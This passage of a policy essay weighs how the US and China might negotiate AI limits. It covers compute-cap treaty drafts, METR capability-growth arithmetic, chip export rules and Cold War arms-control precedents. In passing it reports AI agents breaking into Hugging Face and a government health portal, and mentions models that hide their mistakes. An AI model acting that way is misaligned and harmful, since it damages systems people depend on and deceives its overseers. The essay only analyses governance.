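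On 30 November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for American legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the outline includes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An expert agency would set these thresholds.

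The waiting period is a conduct rule and the thresholds would be limits, but both would bind American companies first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and that he would keep the restrictions on chip exports. A Chinese negotiator could fairly object that China is being asked to cooperate with a plan that preserves its disadvantage.

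Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Treaties that bind later, and treaties that bind at once

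A conditional treaty would commit the United States and China to stop at a danger threshold that neither had yet reached. A 2025 essay in the South China Morning Post proposed that Trump and Xi sign one. The treaty would restrict development only if models came too close to posing global threats, such as loss of control. A worldwide network of AI safety institutes that included China would judge whether a model was safe. Governments would enforce the rules by controlling access to computing power. These controls would apply equally to both countries and replace the current American export controls.

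The essay argues for a conditional treaty because nobody knows whether dangerous systems are two years away or ten. An unconditional cap might restrict useful work for years before it was needed, whereas a conditional treaty would do little harm if the danger is distant. Some of this thinking comes from earlier proposals for companies. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers pause certain activities when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails.

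In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) object to waiting for the threshold. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so developers might discover only after training a model that it had crossed the threshold. Governments would then have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

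They therefore drafted a treaty that would bind at once. It measures training in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform:

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |

The ban would cover even new models no larger than some familiar ones. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model of that scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also prohibit research that makes AI more capable in general, but would allow specialised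 uses such as self-driving cars.

Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would lead the executive council and could revise the thresholds. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that someone else might catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. They want other states to join, pressured by sanctions if necessary, and are prepared for the halt to last decades.

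The idea predates the current talks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. The 2025 draft lists its own drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and the risk that inspections leak secrets. It also acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist.

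### Thirty months at the current pace

The first American-Soviet talks on strategic arms opened in November 1969 and led to signed agreements in May 1972, about 30 months later. AI could change a great deal in that time. The research organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Over 30 months, that length would grow about 20-fold if it doubled every 7 months, or about 180-fold if it doubled every 4 months.

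| Time that passes | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months of exchanging practices | 8-fold | about 3-fold |
| 30 months of negotiation | about 180-fold | about 20-fold |
| 12 months of exchange, then 30 of negotiation | about 1,450-fold | 64-fold |

Both doubling times have some support. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, but 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found a doubling time of about 4 months for cyber capability, using METR's stricter measure, which requires the system to succeed 80 percent of the time.

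These figures are extrapolations from measurements that are near their upper limit. In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours, a 20-fold increase would mean tasks that take a person about eight working weeks, and a 180-fold increase would mean tasks that take well over a year. Nobody has tested a model on tasks that long. A shortage of chips or money could slow the trend, and AI systems that do more of the research could speed it up. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities.

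Task length is also a poor measure of danger. A model that can work for a year on accounting software may be less dangerous than one that can find a weakness in a power grid in an hour. The arithmetic shows how much the models under negotiation could change before anyone signed an agreement, but not when they would become dangerous.

Governments that negotiated immediately would also face the 180-fold increase, so not all of it should count against learning first. Learning first adds the delay before bargaining begins. At the faster rate, a year's delay would allow a further eightfold increase in capabilities. Nothing would be lost if that year settled definitions that negotiators would otherwise have spent a year arguing about. Kimmel hopes for something like this, but nobody has shown that it would happen.

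The arithmetic gives stronger support to slowing down during the talks. If governments stretched the doubling time from 4 months to 8, the increase over a 30-month negotiation would be about 13-fold instead of 180-fold. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a much smaller slowdown, equal to half to three-quarters of one doubling at the faster rate.

Delay could also make limits harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 16 over 30 months. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then do what about 250 could do when the talks opened, and to maintain the original standard, inspectors would have to track single chips. Meanwhile, companies would make and sell more chips, and governments might begin to build secret facilities. Inspectors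 may not be able to check a cap even today, but waiting would probably not make it easier.

### The risk of limiting the wrong thing

Critics of hurried limits can use the same factor of 16 to argue that a cap set early would permit much more capable models by the time the treaty was signed. Suppose negotiators agreed on a cap of 10²⁴ training operations on the first day and took 30 months to finish the rest of the treaty. A model trained at the cap would then be as capable as one that had needed about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations at the start.

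Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Developers have since found ways to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, which a cap on training would not limit. A treaty that counted only training operations might reassure both governments while models became more dangerous in other ways.

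The draft treaty would forbid the research that produces these gains and let the executive council adjust the thresholds. That deals with the problem on paper, but the research ban is the most intrusive part of the agreement. Officials would have to interview scientists and encourage whistleblowers, and each government would have to trust that the other was doing so honestly.

Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing. Thresholds would address the danger more directly, since they would prohibit a model that could design a pathogen however little it cost to train. But the states would need a shared test for that ability, so they would still have to do the work that Sheehan and Kimmel want the dialogue to begin with.

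The Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank where Fist and Khan work, would use the time to give the government better options. It wants Congress to provide at least $84 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it wants intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign AI development. These steps would help the government pick a sensible limit later, but they would not slow AI development in the meantime.

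A flawed limit could still be better than none if negotiators set it cautiously and made it easy to revise. Scher and colleagues accept that their cap might prove too strict, because they think setting it too high would be far worse. Someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely than they do, or who expects AI to cure major diseases within a decade, as Amodei does, will weigh those errors differently. More information about Chinese testing would not settle that disagreement.

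### Two governments that do not want to slow down

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" and said the United States would not allow anything that might "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. In the same speech, he called the technology almost completely good but said it had bad elements that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China.

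Bessent gave a different reason on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, which quotes the remark, wrote that Chinese cooperation could change the American calculation if Bessent meant this literally, but that he may have been giving a convenient reason for a decision already made.

The evidence from Beijing is less direct. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, the Communist Party newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and keep the country out of global AI governance. The newspaper was rejecting a slowdown, or at least one that an American company designed and that leaves the export controls in place. But this is a newspaper's opinion, and other Chinese statements are more open to negotiation. A post from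 the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers took as a signal of Beijing's terms for the September talks, called for the two sides to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. It also demanded that Washington first prove that its rules bind American companies. The Center cites a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of AI abilities that could do serious harm.

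The two governments' reasons matter because a treaty can solve only some of these problems. The South China Morning Post essay calls a treaty the classic answer when each country would accept limits but fears that the other would gain by ignoring them. Bessent's remark fits that description, but Trump's fits it only partly, if at all. When he rejected Amodei's plan in September, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. If he would rather win the race than have both sides slow down, assurances that China will slow down too would not persuade him to accept limits.

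Still, the Trump administration has held back American models. Its export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress describes this as, in effect, a secret licensing system. So the administration will delay a model that alarms it, at least when it can make the decision alone and reverse it later. An international commitment would limit that freedom, and this may be Trump's main objection.

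### Drafting a commitment while learning

Negotiators could try to pursue limits and learning at the same time rather than choose between them. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, goes partway toward this. He welcomes the incident channel but notes that a warning comes only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

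A conditional commitment needs a trigger, such as a model's score on a test of its ability to help make a biological weapon. It also needs a response, such as a halt to further training, and a standard for resuming training. Lawyers and diplomats could draft the response and the standard while technical experts compared tests and looked for a trigger both sides could accept. Even Scher and colleagues would move to their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, and the working group the Center proposed would start by sharing practices.

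Someone who wants a conditional treaty and someone who wants only an exchange could send the same engineers to compare the same tests, which removes much of the dispute over the first few meetings. They would still disagree about how the results might be used, and delegates would be as wary of supplying results that could trigger a halt as of supplying results that could set a ceiling.

Supporters of learning first would leave the trigger unspecified until both sides trusted a test. People who fear that dangerous models could arrive within two years would instead set a deadline, and a cautious limit would apply by default if the two sides had not agreed by then. The deadline would force the exchange to produce something, but a government that disliked the default could refuse to take part.

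Drafting in parallel is least useful to people who think the danger may already be here. The Center for American Progress accepts that frontier models may already have outstripped people's ability to understand and control them. Scher and colleagues propose a ban that would cover training runs smaller than some that companies had completed by 2025. For people with this concern, a treaty that takes effect only at a future threshold starts too late, and the months spent drafting it add to the danger. They would need some restraint to begin before the treaty was ready. One modest option would be a waiting period like Amodei's, applied in both countries for as long as the talks lasted, but neither government has publicly proposed one.

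## The case for attaching conditions

People who want to learn first and people who want immediate limits agree that the two governments should meet. Others in both capitals are more guarded. They think a meeting gives the rival something of value, so a government should get something in return, talk only while it is ahead, or keep the agenda so small that little can go wrong.

Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation at the Geneva talks with Chinese officials, is the most sceptical American cited here. In an interview before the September summit, he said that the Americans had taken their mandate seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", according to WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He doubts that Beijing will ever put worries about AI above its geopolitical ambitions, but he would accept cooperation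 in a few small areas where both countries face a specific national security risk.

Center advised the next American negotiators to expect little, to have a way to "test, press and verify" whatever China agreed to, and to remember that the United States must lead in AI. This advice is compatible with unconditional talks, because an American delegation could attend every session and still refuse to sign any agreement it couldn't verify.

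Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects even less. He said the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. McGuire thinks cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in talks, because they could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

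His assessment supports keeping the talks small, but it is a poor argument for attaching conditions to them. If the two governments can barely sustain a warning line and a second meeting, demanding concessions is more likely to end the talks than to improve them.

### A lead as protection

Bessent says American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is the most common reason for talking only from strength. He said attackers were already using such models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A lead could help because an American company with the strongest model could search American software for weaknesses before anyone else had a tool that good, and engineers could repair them first.

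This protects against a hostile user of someone else's model, but not against an accident with a country's own models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on models from OpenAI, a company in the leading country. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

The lead may also be short. Center puts the best Chinese companies only a few months behind. Bessent told CNBC that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips. Both could be right, since Chinese developers also train models on American chips that they buy or rent. A lead of a few months gives American engineers only that long to make repairs, and hospitals and power companies often take longer to update their software.

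Kimmel thinks the nuclear precedent is evidence against some people's hope that a lead will also produce better terms. China appears to be racing for nuclear parity because it does not want to negotiate controls from behind, and he considers this the stronger parallel to AI. If he is right, a growing American lead would delay an agreement. Center says China now has several capable models, which give it confidence, and that its leaders speak a little more openly about safety than they did in 2024. These observations fit Kimmel's view, though Center does not draw that conclusion himself.

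### What critics fear from the table

Critics worry that a dialogue will turn into pressure to relax chip controls. In Geneva, Chinese officials complained about the controls, and a government that values a good atmosphere may put off measures that would spoil it. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a machine-compiled digest of reports from The Straits Times and CNA, offers some support for this worry. It cites American media reports that Trump had delayed tougher chip limits. When reporters asked him on 16 November how hard to press Beijing, he replied that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

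The pressure in that example came from a leaders' summit about trade, which would have happened without any AI talks. Washington had also relaxed some controls long before the dialogue opened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export certain advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Cancelling the AI dialogue would therefore remove only one of several occasions for a bargain over chips.

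A second worry is that each side could gather intelligence from the other's questions as well as its answers. If American testers kept asking how Chinese laboratories stop a model from hiding its mistakes, their counterparts could guess that American models had this problem. The former officials in Chow's report treat the same process as a benefit, because Washington would learn about Chinese weaknesses. Each government can hope to learn more than the other, but they cannot both do so, and the country with the better models probably has more to lose.

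Center also describes how delay might serve Beijing. Chinese leaders can see growing American opposition to new data centres and hear the heads of American companies asking to slow down. They may decide to let the United States struggle with those questions while Chinese companies sell their models around the world and say little about safety.

This plan would work only if the Americans slowed down, which Trump has refused to do. The plan would be a more serious concern if Congress adopted something like Amodei's waiting period. Center adds that Chinese officials who took safety seriously would take the same American warnings as a reason to worry about their own companies.

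### Respect, fairness and reciprocity

Chinese officials have their own conditions, though they usually phrase them as principles. On the Monday after the Washington summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue exchanges on AI and described the dialogue as resting on respect, fairness and reciprocity (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Ambassador Xie Feng used the same three words for the whole relationship that the two presidents had agreed to build, speaking at the New York dinner where Bessent set out the American plan in November (凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026).

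According to the Chinese readouts of the Shenzhen meeting, both leaders accepted the formula, but they may not mean the same thing by it. In Shenzhen, Trump praised better balance in a "very lopsided" trade relationship. A trade negotiator can judge reciprocity by comparing tariffs and purchases.

Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, says that for AI the word would mean each side telling the other how it reports safety incidents, evaluates models, runs red teams, detects deepfakes and traces where content came from. China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks for risk assessment, technology review or compliance that the United States had written alone, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

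An American negotiator could agree to much of this. If the two sides compared tests for dangerous biological knowledge, for instance, Cai's principle would require the Americans to explain their own results as well as examine China's, and to let Chinese experts help choose the test. Washington could meet this condition without giving up any chips, because it concerns how the talks work.

She also wants a narrow scope that includes AI-enabled fraud, cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. In May, she warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talent. Six months later, Washington restricted the cloud services that Chinese companies use.

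The complaint that Washington proposes cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports to China was already prominent by then. On 12 November, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily called this a contradiction and asked Washington not to politicise technology or form rival blocs. Yet the editorial supported the dialogue as a way to manage risk, and its summary contains no demand that any export control be lifted first.

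An American official would see no contradiction between safety talks, which aim to prevent accidents, and chip controls, which aim to slow a military competitor. But the same chips can run a safety test, a commercial service or a weapons programme, so a Chinese laboratory that loses access to them also loses some of its capacity for safety work. The complaint therefore has some force, even if the controls are justified.

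Beijing also prefers to give the United Nations the central role in AI governance, as Guo repeated in September. Cai agrees that governance must not be limited to a few powers, and wants developing countries to take part. But the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, argued in a May essay that only China and the United States had the capacity, resources and convening power to push the world towards effective rules.

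Sun Chenghao suggests combining the two by starting with the existing understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, extending it to Britain, France and Russia, and then taking it to the United Nations. That would be hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation". It need not obstruct the bilateral talks if it remains an aim for later, but it would if Beijing refused to discuss testing until Washington accepted a United Nations body.

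Sun would leave chips to separate meetings. Xiao Qian, his colleague at Tsinghua, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and favours narrow subjects, such as technical exchanges on evaluation and exercises for officials to practise responding to an AI accident. According to the newsletter's summaries, none of these scholars makes relief from chip controls a condition for talks. But they were writing in May, when the two presidents had just agreed to a dialogue, and people who study AI governance are more likely than other officials to want one. Commentary from accounts linked to the state broadcaster has been more suspicious.

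### The 2015 promise on hacking

American critics often say that China does not keep its promises, and in technology they usually cite the pledge against commercial hacking that Obama and Xi made in September 2015.

The pledge covered only theft meant to help companies compete, because both countries spy and neither intended to stop. An intelligence service's hackers could still steal a jet engine design to judge how well a foreign fighter performs, but not to give it to a manufacturer. The victim's network records would look the same in both cases. Investigators would have to find out who received the files and why the hackers took them, and the government that employs the hackers controls most of that evidence.

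The Obama administration obtained the pledge by putting pressure on China. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and before Xi's visit American officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions. Washington threatened penalties for hacking in order to reduce hacking. It did not offer China a concession on another subject, so this pressure differs from linkage as critics of the AI talks imagine it.

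The evidence on compliance is mixed. The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (June 2016) that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen markedly. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the 2015 pledge, and FireEye also credited Chinese military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and earlier American measures. Some groups changed their methods instead of stopping. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals over a long hacking campaign against technology companies, and American officials said the campaign broke the pledge. Beijing denied the accusation.

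The critics are right that the promise did not last, though it may have helped for a time. The case supports the Center's demand for verification more than it supports requiring a concession before talks begin. A larger concession from either side in 2015 would not have helped anyone prove a hacker's intent. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it required governments to report only "malicious" incidents, because investigators often cannot tell at first whether a runaway agent was an accident or an attack. A promise to report any AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network, whatever the reason, would be easier to check.

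### A chip rule three days before a summit

The second case is more recent. On Monday 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies using American chips in other countries. The Department said it wanted to stop them from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements", according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*.

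A Chinese developer that cannot import an advanced chip can rent time on one in, say, Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report what they are doing. The remote-access requirement does not cover systems that recommend products or posts, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*.

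This was a substantial restriction. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The effect will depend on how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

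| Date in November | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 | The Commerce Department issues the rule |
| 17 | China's commerce and foreign ministries condemn it and threaten a response |
| 18 | Xi calls for closer coordination on AI among Asia-Pacific economies |
| 19 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 24 | China extends its pause on a ban on mineral exports to the United States |

China's statements were harsh. Guo called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to return to "consultation and cooperation" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Neither statement threatened to end the AI dialogue.

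*Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi was still calling for coordination on AI two days after the rule, and that American officials said Trump did not plan to raise the scandal at Nvidia that had preceded the rule. In its readout of the Shenzhen meeting, China asked for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention chips, HeadTopics reports. The readout quoted Xi as saying that the two sides should manage differences they could not yet resolve.

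This is good evidence that Beijing will sometimes keep talking during a serious dispute over technology. It also weakens the claim that dialogue makes Washington lenient on chips, since Bessent, who leads the AI talks, reportedly pushed the rule through himself.

But Beijing had other reasons for restraint. The two presidents were due to meet again in December, and Xi has a major party congress next year. Trump was lobbying Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, its former chief executive and a prominent opponent of chip controls, and the company reinstated him on 23 November. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that China was "having some patience" while American agencies worked out what they wanted, and might still act later. The rule may also have soured the AI session planned for that month, as *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* in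 The Straits Times suggested it could. A new working group of officials is easier to derail than a summit between presidents.

The episode shows less about whether export controls could win concessions, because Washington did not offer to lift them in exchange for anything. In the statement Reuters quoted, the Commerce Department described a loophole it wanted to close but named nothing China could do in return for relief. Export controls are useful in bargaining only if the government is willing to lift them, and lifting them would stop them from keeping chips from a rival. Someone who believes the American lead is the best protection therefore has little reason to give it up for a safety promise.

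The chips that Washington already lets China buy would not win many concessions either. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip China may buy under licence, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few. Trump has suggested that the more powerful Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, but by then China would concede less to get them.

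China has bargained successfully over exports. In December 2024 it retaliated against American chip controls by banning shipments to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. It suspended the ban under the 2025 trade truce, and on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its export controls helped make Washington back down in last year's trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

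Minerals suit such a bargain because customs officers can count the shipments, and either government can stop its side of the exchange within days if the other cheats. In a trade of chips for safety, China would keep the chips it had received even if it later stopped testing its models, and American officials might not find out.

### What a condition gives away

People who favour unconditional talks reply that conditions let either side block work on preventing accidents. Suppose Beijing refused to run a joint exercise on AI accidents until Washington withdrew the November rule. Washington would almost certainly keep the rule, and neither country would get the exercise. Suppose an American company's AI agent then accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, the kind of incident Kyle Chan expects a warning line to cover. Chinese officials would know less about whom to call and what to ask because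 their own government had refused the exercise to put pressure on Washington.

The more conditions each side attaches, the more likely the talks are to stop. If Washington made the AI talks depend on China's conduct in cyberspace, and Beijing made them depend on chips and Taiwan, a quarrel over any of the three would be enough to stop them. In 2024, China suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful when tensions are high, though he thought its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

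Supporters of conditions can answer that a government that will attend no matter what has given up its simplest way to object, which is refusing to attend. The Americans need some response if the Chinese side again sends diplomats to complain about export controls, and so do Chinese officials if the Americans ask for test results and offer none of their own.

A delegation that hears only prepared statements from the other side can send fewer engineers next time, withhold its own test methods or decline to sign a joint text, while its government keeps the hotline open. These penalties apply to the part of the talks that went badly, and the other side can end them by behaving better in the same talks. Washington's 2015 threat of sanctions was similarly aimed at the conduct it wanted to change.

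How much a government can reasonably demand also depends on what it offers. A government loses little by warning a rival about a runaway agent, and the warning may help both countries, so it makes little sense to attach conditions to it. Chips, access to a company's strongest model and a binding limit on training are valuable, and a government would be careless to give them away without a verified commitment in return.

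## What the arms-control record shows about the order of steps

American and Soviet officials faced a similar choice about nuclear weapons, and their history only partly supports building shared understanding before negotiating limits. The two governments opened a hotline in 1963, argued about missile defence in 1967, promised in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and limited their missiles in 1972. That sequence seems to fit this order, but they also agreed to some limits early, with little shared understanding, and the accident agreement grew out of talks that were already about limits.

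### The argument at Glassboro

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct line for emergencies, using a transatlantic cable and a radio circuit, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a summary on the website Atomic Archive. Neither side had to give up a weapon or settle a dispute to get it. The line carried only what the leaders chose to send, so neither government learned much from it about the other's plans.

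The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. Later that month the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, came to New York for a United Nations session on the war, and President Johnson met him at Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson wanted talks on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), the interceptors that both countries were developing to shoot down incoming warheads. Over lunch his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the American case against ABMs to Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused".

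The case against missile defences was roughly that they would drive both sides to build more weapons and could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose Moscow builds enough interceptors to stop 100 warheads. American planners have to assume that the interceptors work, so they add more than 100 warheads to make sure that enough still get through. Because a missile costs less than the defence against it, the attacker can always keep up, and both countries end up poorer without being safer. In a crisis, a country that struck first might hope to intercept the few missiles its enemy had left, which would give the enemy a reason to fire early.

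Kosygin did not accept this. According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, he replied that the real trouble was the unreasonable growth of offensive weapons. He was shocked that McNamara had argued in a recent speech that offence was cheaper than defence, and thought this a commercial way to look at the problem. He also thought the Americans were proposing limits on defences alone. That afternoon Johnson told him that they wanted to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons.

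Part of the quarrel was therefore a misunderstanding about scope, which one conversation could clear up. The disagreement about defence lasted longer, but in May 1972 the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which banned nationwide defences and let each country defend two small areas with up to 100 interceptors in each. The two governments signed a temporary freeze on offensive missile launchers the same day. Moscow had accepted the American position on defence, and Kosygin had got the link to offensive weapons he had asked for.

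### Two rounds of linkage

Kosygin also objected at Glassboro that talks on cutting military budgets would be academic while the Vietnam War continued, and he wanted to discuss Vietnam and the Middle East before arms. Johnson thought discussions would be a step in the right direction even if the two sides disagreed. He asked several times for a date and place where McNamara could meet Soviet officials, but did not get one.

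A State Department history of relations under Johnson says that Soviet leaders delayed an arms-control agreement by linking it to settlements in both regions. They had neither settlement when Kosygin agreed to missile talks in June 1968, in an exchange of letters described in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The two governments announced the talks on 1 July. The position on Vietnam had improved a little, since American and North Vietnamese negotiators had begun meeting in Paris in May, but the war continued for years.

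Kosygin then proposed opening the talks in Geneva on 30 September. His draft letter (Kosygin, 1968) suggested a joint announcement covering offensive missiles and defences. The White House planned to announce a summit on 21 August, but on the evening of the 20th Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin told Johnson at the White House that Soviet-led forces were invading Czechoslovakia. At about the same time, Secretary of State Dean Rusk was telling a Democratic Party committee that he expected early talks with Moscow on limiting missiles, the Washington Post (1968) reported.

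Johnson postponed the announcement. By September he was trying to revive the summit, and Moscow was willing. Charles Bohlen, one of the State Department's leading Soviet specialists, warned that a meeting would look as if Washington condoned the invasion and would weaken its efforts to strengthen NATO. After Richard Nixon won the November election, Johnson's advisers urged him to go ahead before momentum was lost. Defense Secretary Clark Clifford thought a new team could need a year to prepare. Nixon told Moscow that he objected to a summit before he took office, and the plan fell through in December.

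Nixon then delayed the talks again, hoping Moscow would help him over Vietnam, but he got little help. The delegations met in Helsinki in November 1969, more than 13 months after Kosygin's proposed date. The invasion caused only part of that delay, since Johnson was ready to resume within weeks. The change of president and Nixon's attempt to link the talks to Vietnam caused the rest.

Weapons technology advanced during the delay. On 16 August 1968, four days before the invasion, the United States had flight-tested its first missiles able to send several warheads to separate targets. It began deploying them in June 1970, and the 1972 agreements did not limit them. Nobody can know whether talks starting in September 1968 would have prevented the deployment, because the American military badly wanted the new missiles. But giving them up was easier while they were still being tested. People who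 want AI limits discussed from the first session can fairly cite this case.

By 1972 both governments had become more reluctant to let other disputes interfere with the arms talks. Two weeks before the Moscow summit, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships used. Soviet leaders had by then spent two and a half years negotiating a deal they wanted. They protested the mining but still received Nixon and signed the missile agreements.

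### How Moscow changed its mind about missile defence

American scientists had been making McNamara's argument to Soviet colleagues for several years before Glassboro. They did so at the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries have met since 1957, and in a smaller Soviet-American group led by Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist. According to the National Security Archive, Doty described mutual deterrence in 1967 as an "unpleasant code by which to live" that had nevertheless worked.

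Political scientists call such a network an *epistemic community*, meaning a group of specialists whose recognised expertise gives them a claim to advise governments. According to a study from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, Pugwash and the Doty group played a major part in getting the Soviet Union to adopt an American approach to arms control that had been quite alien to it, and to change its position on missile defence radically. This may be because senior Soviet scientists could explain the idea to officials who would have suspected a trick if they had heard it only from an American defense secretary.

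It is much harder to show that the scientists' explanations decided the matter, because Soviet leaders soon had other reasons to want a ban. At the time of Glassboro, the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow and the United States had not decided to deploy one. Three months later McNamara announced an American system, and in August 1969 a later version survived in the Senate by one vote. Even without Pugwash, Soviet leaders could have noticed that the Americans were likely to build the better defence and decided that neither country should have one.

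Parity matters too. The United States stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054, and the Soviet Union roughly caught up around the time the talks opened. The 1972 freeze therefore did not leave Moscow permanently behind, as a freeze in 1967 would have. Both countries also faced large bills for missile defences that might not work. Johnson told Kosygin at Glassboro that an agreement on such defences could prevent an increase in the US military budget.

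*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful arms agreements have served several purposes at once, because their supporters never agreed on what arms control was for. For example, backers of the ABM Treaty could hope that it would reduce weapons, make the nuclear balance more stable or give their own side an advantage. If that is right, negotiators need to agree on a text but can have different reasons for signing it.

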